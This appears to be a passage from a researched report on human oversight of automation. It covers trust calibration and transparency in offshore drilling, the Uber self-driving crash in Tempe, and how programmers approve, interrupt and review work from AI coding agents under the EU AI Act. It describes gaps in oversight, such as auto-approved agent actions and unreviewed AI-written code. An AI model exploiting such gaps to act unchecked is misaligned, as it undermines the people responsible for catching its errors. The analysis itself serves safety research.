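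The table can be impossible to fill in on a real rig. If a driller ignores a kick warning and a kick follows, the warning was right. But if a driller doubts the software's speed limit for tripping and goes more slowly without incident, nobody learns whether the limit was safe.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and brain activity

Most researchers ask people how much they trust a system. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* (Hopko and Mehta, 2021) describes several problems with this. A questionnaire interrupts the work, records trust only at one moment and may make people think about trust more than they otherwise would. Workers may also give the answers their employer expects. Researchers often write a new questionnaire for each study without validating it, and a comparison of two validated questionnaires found that they measured different things. It is also unclear how a trust rating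 of seven out of ten compares with a reliability of 90%, so the Berlin researchers could not say whose trust was accurate.

An operator's behaviour is easier to compare with the software's performance, because a log can record what the operator accepted and when. But behaviour is a poor measure of trust where contracts, targets or procedures influence the operator's choice, as they did on the Norwegian rigs. This matters less if the company mainly wants to know whether the well is safe, because the driller's actions affect the well in the same way whatever his reasons.

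Physiological measures could in principle track trust continuously without interrupting operators. Hopko and Mehta reviewed eleven studies that manipulated people's trust in automation and recorded their brain activity. Most used electroencephalography, which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the head. The others used magnetic resonance imaging, which locates activity more precisely but requires a scanner. The tasks included taking a quiz with a computer helpline, screening luggage for knives, and judging a vehicle's obstacle detector, which was right either every time or half the time.

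The studies linked trust to many parts of the brain, and Hopko and Mehta doubt that findings from one technology apply to another. Many of these studies also used questionnaires to validate their measurements, so they share some of the questionnaires' faults. Simpler signals are ambiguous too. A driller's heart rate may rise because he is anxious or has just climbed the stairs.

Even a perfect measure of trust would have to be compared with the software's ability in the same situation to show whether operators trust it too much or too little. For a drilling company, the most useful measures are probably how often operators follow the software when it is wrong and how often they override it when it is right. Both can be measured in a simulator, where the instructor knows when the software is wrong. Questionnaires could then help explain the errors, for example by separating distrust of the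 software from operators' overconfidence in their own judgment.

### A changing estimate of confidence

An operator who knows only the software's average reliability still has to guess how reliable it is in each case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an alternative with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural-network aid helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence in its ability to do the task.

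The pilots with the changing estimate had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reduction in stalls is the most important result because it means the display affected how safely the pilots flew as well as what they believed. The reversals are also relevant to drilling, where crews have kept believing a harmless explanation for a kick as evidence against it built up.

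Both groups received some reliability information, so the experiment does not show whether the overall figure was useful. The pilots also had 28 approaches in which to learn what the display meant. Drillers may deal with only a few serious kicks in a career, so they would have to learn in a simulator how much to trust the display.

A changing confidence estimate can help operators choose which recommendations to check. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and gets ten wrong. It gives high confidence for 80 of them, of which two are wrong, and low confidence for the other 20, of which eight are wrong. An operator who checks only the 20 low-confidence recommendations will look at eight of the ten errors. Checking 20 at random would cover two on average.

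But the confidence estimate must also be reliable. If the software in the earlier faulty valve gauge example had calculated its confidence from that same gauge, the estimate might have stayed high while formation fluid flowed into the well. By then, the driller would have learned that high-confidence results rarely need checking. A confidence display can therefore distract operators from errors the software can't detect by directing their attention to the ones it can.

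A company can test the software's confidence estimates against past cases. When the software reports 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time. Testing very high confidence levels takes a lot of data. Software that is right 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 299 independent cases in a row right, so even a perfect record of that length is only fairly good evidence that the software does better than 99%. An update may also make the old record less relevant.

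### Showing what the automation is doing

Designers can show operators what the automation is doing and why, instead of giving a probability. Researchers call this transparency, but the word also has an almost opposite meaning. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) says that engineers in fields such as computer networks call a technology transparent when it works so smoothly that users don't notice it. The paper calls this "seeing-through" transparency, and uses "seeing-into" for displays that reveal how the automation works.

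In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. Skraaning and colleagues cite emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that hiding the function from pilots was a deliberate design choice. Hiding automation that fails safely can free operators to do other work. For instance, a driller doesn't need to see every small correction for the movement of the sea, but does need to know when the corrections have stopped working.

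Nuclear researchers have used simulators to test transparency that lets operators see into the automation's workings. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports that transparency brought the expected benefits when the automation controlled individual plant components. A third experiment, in which the automation carried out the steps of a procedure, did not replicate those benefits. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution about extending the principle to automation that behaves more like an agent.

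One plausible reason is that a component is easier to display. A screen can show a valve's position, its target and whether the controller is moving it. Software that works through a procedure also has to show which step it has reached, which conditions it has checked and what it will do if the next step fails. The third experiment may also have missed a small benefit. But if the difference is real, transparency may help more with a component such as an automatic MPD valve than with the software drilling companies are now trying to develop, which would plan and carry out the drilling of a whole section.

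The most influential framework for showing such information, Chen and colleagues' Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, comes from military research and has three levels. At the first, an agent displays its goals and current actions, which on a rig might include "slowing the string to 0.4 metres a second". The second adds its reasoning, for example that the well pressure is close to its upper limit. The third adds what it expects to happen, for example that the pressure should fall within 20 seconds.

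Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests of this model and found them unconvincing. More transparency improved performance as predicted, but only sometimes. It sometimes increased trust strongly, but in another study it increased trust only in certain blocks of trials. Several studies reported no results on situation awareness. Of the two that did, one found small effects and the other found none. The researchers had also put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays, so it is hard to know which information helped.

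In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ships' navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and grounding, and varied how much of the system's reasoning was visible. They measured awareness, workload and task performance separately, which is sensible because a display that improves one may worsen another. But a navigator who understands what the system intends to do still has to judge whether it is right, and intervene if it isn't.

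Theory is a poor substitute for such tests. In a reply to a critic, Jamieson and Skraaning write that in 20 years of realistic process-control simulations, human-factors models have been of little use in predicting performance. A drilling company should therefore be wary of a supplier whose only argument for a new display is that it makes the software more transparent.

### When an explanation makes bad advice convincing

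Control rooms are also starting to get advisory software. Idaho National Laboratory has developed several versions of a support system for nuclear operators that detects faults, diagnoses them and recommends a response, but leaves the action to the crew. Skraaning and colleagues leave open how much of the system's logic operators need to understand. In *Responsible use of AI in the petroleum industry*, a presentation for the certification company DNV, Markussen (2024) warns that as AI systems become more capable and complex, people find it harder to understand them and compensate for their weaknesses.

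Explanations can change operators' trust without calibrating it, because they can increase trust in wrong advice as well as right advice. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, Oduor (2006) found that showing people a decision aid's algorithm, in either words or pictures, affected both their reported trust and their performance.

An explanation can lead operators to accept more wrong advice even as their overall accuracy improves. Measuring separately how often they reject right advice and how often they accept wrong advice can reveal this. Suppose software is right 90% of the time, and operators without an explanation accept 80% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice. With an explanation, they accept 95% and 60%. Their share of correct decisions rises from 79% to nearly 90%, but they accept twice as much wrong advice, which on a rig might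 include a wrong account of what caused a kick.

The content of an explanation probably matters. If the mud tanks are filling up, software might tell the driller that the crew is transferring fluid between tanks. This could be true and still wrongly reassure him during a kick, because fluid may also be coming from the well. It would be more useful for the software to report that the transfer accounts for three of the five extra cubic metres. The driller would then have a reason to look for the source of the other two, even if the software had concluded that the well was stable. For other advice, designers could likewise show the evidence that doesn't fit the recommendation. Operators might then reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice, so a trial would have to measure both rates.

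Operators also need to keep adjusting their trust after they have learned to use a system. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, stress that people have to recalibrate when an AI system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other sources. A general explanation of the method, given once in training, cannot alert a driller that a sensor has started to drift.

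### What the driller, the MPD operator and the planner need to know

*A technical perspective to human oversight in complex drilling automation systems*, by Rodica Mihai and her co-authors at NORCE, addresses this problem through three "what if" scenarios involving an autonomous drilling system, an AI-based MPD system and a planning tool built on a language model. Havtil's article about the paper explains that people running an operation need to understand the uncertainty in the data and the system's actions, while people in more supervisory roles need to understand the system's limitations. The general problems come from these scenarios, but the figures below are invented to show what the information might look like.

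In the first scenario, the autonomous system acts on uncertain data. Suppose the screen shows the pressure at the bottom of the well as 475 bar, and the pore pressure is 465 bar. If the estimate typically errs by about 2 bar (one standard deviation of a normal distribution), there is less than a one-in-a-million chance that the true pressure is below 465. If it typically errs by 8 bar, the chance is about 11%. The number on the screen is the same in both cases, so the driller needs to see the uncertainty as well.

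The operator also needs to know how much time he has. If the margin is 10 bar and shrinking by half a bar a minute, he has about 20 minutes, which may be long enough to investigate before taking control. If it is shrinking by 5 bar a minute, he has two minutes, and should probably act first and look for the cause later. The software should warn him as soon as the trend is clear rather than wait for a full explanation, which is of little use once the margin has gone.

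The MPD operator in the second scenario, who supervises the software, needs to know which sensor caused the valve to move and whether an independent measurement agrees with it. A list of everything the software has calculated would not help much. With the faulty gauge, the display could show that the valve pressure was on target but the pressure at the blowout preventer had fallen by 15 bar. The display should show this disagreement when it starts, before the operator has settled on an explanation. If the driller has a separate screen, it should show the same disagreement, because he may be about to stop the pumps.

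The planner in the third scenario has more time, possibly days, but the language model can make mistakes that look normal on the page. A plan might give the mud's density as 1.05 kilograms per litre instead of 1.50. In a well 3,000 metres deep, the pressure of the mud column would then be about 309 bar instead of 441, which could be far too low to hold back the formation fluid. The model might produce a persuasive justification for the wrong figure, so asking it for one isn't an independent check. The planner needs to see where each number came from and recalculate the critical ones with separate software. If the plan reaches the rig without a record of its assumptions, the driller will have much less time to find the mistake.

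Some information is mainly useful after something has gone wrong. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility, which lets operators understand and predict the automation, from traceability, which lets companies and regulators find out why it failed. An investigator may need every calculation and data value from the past hour, but a driller would be worse off having to read them during a kick.

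### Keeping the extra information manageable

Drillers already have too many screens and alarms, so explanations might overload them. Tests of the military transparency model have not established whether they would. Skraaning and colleagues found mostly weak and statistically non-significant effects on workload, though one study found large effects on some aspects of it. The tests also did not take place in a driller's cabin. Mihai accepts that designers have to limit the information so that it improves awareness.

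Showing only some explanations would reduce the driller's workload. If the software gives one recommendation a minute and each explanation takes ten seconds to read, he spends about 17% of his time reading. If it explains only the 20% of recommendations it is least confident in, he spends about 3%. In the earlier example, those recommendations contained eight of the ten errors. The driller should still be able to open the other explanations, and a warning that independent sensors disagree should appear regardless of the software's stated confidence.

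*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and proposes software that estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when. The software might give an overloaded operator a short warning and include the reasons when the operator has more time. This could reduce workload, but it depends on estimating the operator's state correctly. If the software mistook an anxious driller for a busy one, it might hide the explanation he was looking for. A fixed rule for urgent warnings would be easier for drillers to learn.

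Better use of the existing displays may be a safer place to start. *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations* (Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues, 2025), a review of nine articles on automation in the petroleum sector, reports that alarms without context make it harder for operators to diagnose a problem. It recommends showing trends for both normal and abnormal conditions. One of the reviewed articles also recommends that the system save an operator's starting point when he leaves the normal screen to investigate something, so that he can easily return to it. However, the review found little empirical evidence on which specific design changes work.

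*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) argues that oversight requires both enough knowledge of the system and the power to intervene. A clear warning about the MPD valve is of limited use if the operator doesn't know how to switch the valve to manual control, or if company procedures discourage him from doing so.

In its report on the Vår Energi audit, the Norwegian regulator Havtil writes that earlier audits had found several situations on rigs in which automated drilling systems did not present information in a way that let crews step in effectively when the automation failed. Havtil issued an order to Vår Energi after the audit, on 5 February 2026 (Havtil, 2026). Companies could also test the displays when they qualify drilling software. Drillers would work in a simulator with sound advice, wrong advice and faulty sensors, and the company would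 measure how often they accepted wrong advice, how often they rejected sound advice and how long they took to regain control.

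## Supervising vehicles and AI agents

Test drivers supervise self-driving cars, and programmers hand work to AI agents that can run for 45 minutes without help. Like drillers, both watch software that is usually right and have to step in when it isn't. A fatal crash in Arizona shows how monitoring can lapse when a company does little to support it. Software development records show how checking changes when AI produces work faster than people can read it.

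### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and the software, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the trip from the car's data and video, and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

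The operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. Her longest look, on an earlier lap of the same road, lasted 26.5 seconds. At the speed limit of 45 miles an hour (72 km/h), a car covers more than 500 metres in that time. She last looked down six seconds before the impact, looked up one second before it and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react. Even a three-second glance away from the road could therefore be too long, and seven of the 23 lasted at least that long.

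The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, so Uber was relying on its operators to handle a common situation that the software was not designed for.

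The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait another second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. The software did not alert her until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before the impact. Even then, it planned only to slow down gradually, because it braked hard only if that could prevent a collision entirely. Uber worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres, so it accepted a greater risk of missing a danger than most alarm designers do and depended on the operator to make up for it.

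Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking prevented a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

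### One operator and an unwatched camera

When the operator began her training, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. A second person might have seen the danger, and would also have reminded the operator of her responsibilities. Experiments with two-person crews cast some doubt on the first benefit, since pairs missed unflagged problems as often as individuals did. The reminder may have mattered more in this case, because few people would watch television at work with a colleague beside them.

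A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The operator in the crash had a clean disciplinary record, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had recently earned a performance award. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash, so her clean record was little evidence of how she worked.

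The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of vehicle testing.

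The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency, but people in the complacency experiments neglected a gauge because researchers had given them other work. The operator chose to watch a show, and the NTSB describes one of her long looks away from the road as deliberate. Boredom may explain more of her distraction than complacency does. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and most of her job was waiting for something to go wrong. Still, investigators did not measure boredom, and one crash is not enough to tell how often operators stopped watching.

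When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay from its own software. The NTSB wrote that the second operator and the camera "begin to address" the problems with oversight, but gave no figures on whether operators watched the road more. The braking changes are easier to defend because they protect pedestrians even when the operator isn't watching.

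### Approving and interrupting an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools, for example to run programs or send messages. The AI company Anthropic makes a programming agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action, though users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is the work the agent does before it next stops, and people with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for experienced users.

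Automatically approving more of an agent's actions doesn't necessarily reduce oversight, because users can also supervise it in other ways. A user who has to approve dozens of harmless steps may start clicking "yes" without reading them, much as some students in Berlin opened the right readings without taking them in. A user who lets the agent run can follow its general direction and stop it when it goes wrong. British rail signallers similarly leave routine routes to the software and overrule it where they expect a poor decision. Anthropic therefore advises regulators not to require approval of every action. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in rules that don't slow the agent down.

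The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the figures more cautiously and notes that experienced users do not intervene much more often than new users, letting about 91 of every 100 turns run without interruption. In a sample of interruptions, only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those proportions also hold for experienced users, they correct the agent in about three turns in 100, compared with fewer than two for new users.

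Anthropic also accepts that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions. Some people who found the agent unreliable may have given up before reaching 750 sessions, which would leave the experienced group more trusting on average. Above all, the study does not show how many of the agent's mistakes users caught. An interruption rate of 9% could be excellent or poor, depending on how common mistakes are.

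Human involvement was also lower on harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The true figures may be lower, because Anthropic used its own model to classify the records and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only when the agent recognizes that it is uncertain, so it doesn't prevent errors the agent makes confidently.

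### When people cannot review everything

Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, output per active developer had roughly doubled.

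The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%.

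The total number of pull requests also grew, with about 310 at the end for every 100 in the early period. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful review than before. But the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. A manager who counted only completed reviews would see an improvement, although far more unreviewed code was entering the product.

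Two common measures of quality hardly changed. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, though it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The revert rate, which is the share that undid earlier changes, declined slightly. The merge rate is a weak measure of review quality, because a reviewer who approves everything would also have a high merge rate. The revert rate is more informative, since careless review should let through more faults that developers later have to undo. Its stability is therefore some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

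However, developers can revert only the faults they notice. Suppose that 2% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of them, giving a revert rate of 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4% but developers, who now read less of the code, notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 1%, while unnoticed faults have tripled from 1% to 3% of changes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The number of pull requests that fixed bugs also grew faster than the total, though the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

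The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and an explicit speed target, so its experience may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests it came mainly from a few prolific contributors. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project rarely merged changes without review. Projects that did merge unreviewed changes skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

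Reviewing the riskiest code changes first is sensible when time is short, as long as people judge the risk correctly. They may underestimate the risk of changes to tests, because these do not alter the product. Developers rely on tests to catch errors in other code, so a faulty test can let a dangerous change through later. A driller would face a similar problem if he stopped checking a sensor because it only monitored another machine.

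How much reviewers can check also depends on what else they are doing. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a submarine crew member who operates the combat system and would also watch for cyber attacks on nearly a thousand connected devices. It proposes estimating the operator's workload from data the submarine already records, such as depth, recent manoeuvres and the number of nearby vessels. When the estimate is high, software would handle more of the low-value alerts itself. When outside connections make an attack more likely, it would pass more alerts to the operator.

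This avoids putting sensors on the crew, but Conklin and colleagues have not tested it. They call their central claim, that such data can predict how well people review, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". They also acknowledge that the system could encourage busy operators to approve the remaining alerts without thinking. To counter this, they would keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly make operators review some cases themselves. Researchers could test the claim by planting known errors among the alerts and checking whether operators miss more of them when the estimated workload is high.

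### Article 14 and the duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

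These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. In *Designing for human performance is key to ensure AI deployments are safe*, Teigen and Dørum (2024) of Havtil expected offshore AI to count as high-risk if it could affect people's safety or the integrity of an installation. Most of the oil companies that Havtil met in 2023 reported that they did not yet feed AI output directly into safety-critical systems.

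Making someone responsible for oversight achieves little if that person lacks time, information or authority. Uber's operator had the authority to take control at any time, but the software gave her almost no warning, and she had only a few seconds to react even if she was watching. The Askepott crew lacked instructions on what to monitor, and some of the crew on Transocean Enabler felt the threshold for switching to manual was high. The software company's reviewers had the information and the authority, but they had twice as much to review. In each case, a company could have named a responsible person and still had poor oversight, and that person would have been easy to blame if something went wrong.

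Article 26 of the Act addresses part of this problem by requiring organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not specify how many systems one person may supervise or how much time a check should take, so much depends on how regulators interpret "support". Awareness of automation bias alone is a weak protection. Students in Berlin who had practised with an aid that missed faults were far more likely to notice its next miss than those who had only been warned. A company that wanted to comply in substance would let its operators practise with a system that sometimes fails.

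Safety researchers in the petroleum industry often use a broader idea, "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, define it as people's ability, within human limits, to control a system, including its organisation and technology, to avoid accidents. They consider this more useful than human oversight because it also covers staffing, workload, training and learning from accidents. They rank remedies by how far each removes the hazard, so design changes come before procedures and training. By that ranking, better automatic braking in Tempe would come before reminding operators to pay attention.

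Their definition is harder to use as a legal test than Article 14, because a company and a regulator could easily disagree, before an accident, about whether people are able to prevent one. Article 14 at least lists abilities that an inspector can check, such as whether the operator can stop the system. The two approaches could work together if regulators tested those abilities under realistic workloads. Johnsen and Park report that in a crisis it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. A driver can brake much faster because the right action is obvious. But if an operator needs ten minutes to diagnose a fault and has only one minute, a stop button does not give meaningful control.

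### Where the comparison with industry breaks down

A driller supervises one well, usually with an assistant and a toolpusher nearby, while a programmer may run several agents at once. If each agent needs help every 30 minutes and the programmer takes five minutes to understand and solve each problem, six agents would take up all of the programmer's time, leaving none to watch them. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Experiments on people who watch one machine alongside other tasks can show that attention is limited, but not how many agents a person can safely supervise.

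A test car or a drifting rig can leave the operator only seconds to act, and a mistake does physical damage at once. A software agent may act faster than anyone can follow, but programmers can often inspect and test its work before releasing it. A driller has no equivalent way to try out a pressure change before it affects the well. Only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible. At that rate, about eight of every 1,000 actions would be irreversible. Requiring approval for only those eight would demand far less attention than requiring it for all 1,000, provided that the software can identify them reliably.

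AI agents' errors may also be less familiar. A kick can be hard to spot, but it follows physical laws, and drillers can practise recognising it in a simulator. An AI agent can produce a wrong answer that looks like competent work, and a new model may make different mistakes from the last one. Training with known failures therefore has to be repeated more often and will cover less. Supervision is also unusually easy in programming, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, so supervision there may develop more slowly or differently.

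Some systems have no simple safe state to stop in. For a car in city traffic, braking is usually safer than carrying on, though a sudden stop can cause a crash behind it. US guidance for self-driving cars lists a fallback to a "minimal risk condition" among its safety elements. On a rig, the safe response depends on what is happening underground. An AI agent drafting code can usually stop without harm, but one stopped halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them in two incompatible forms. Article 14's requirement for a safe stop is therefore easy to meet for the coding agent, but the agent moving records needs a way to finish or undo the transfer before anyone gives it the task.
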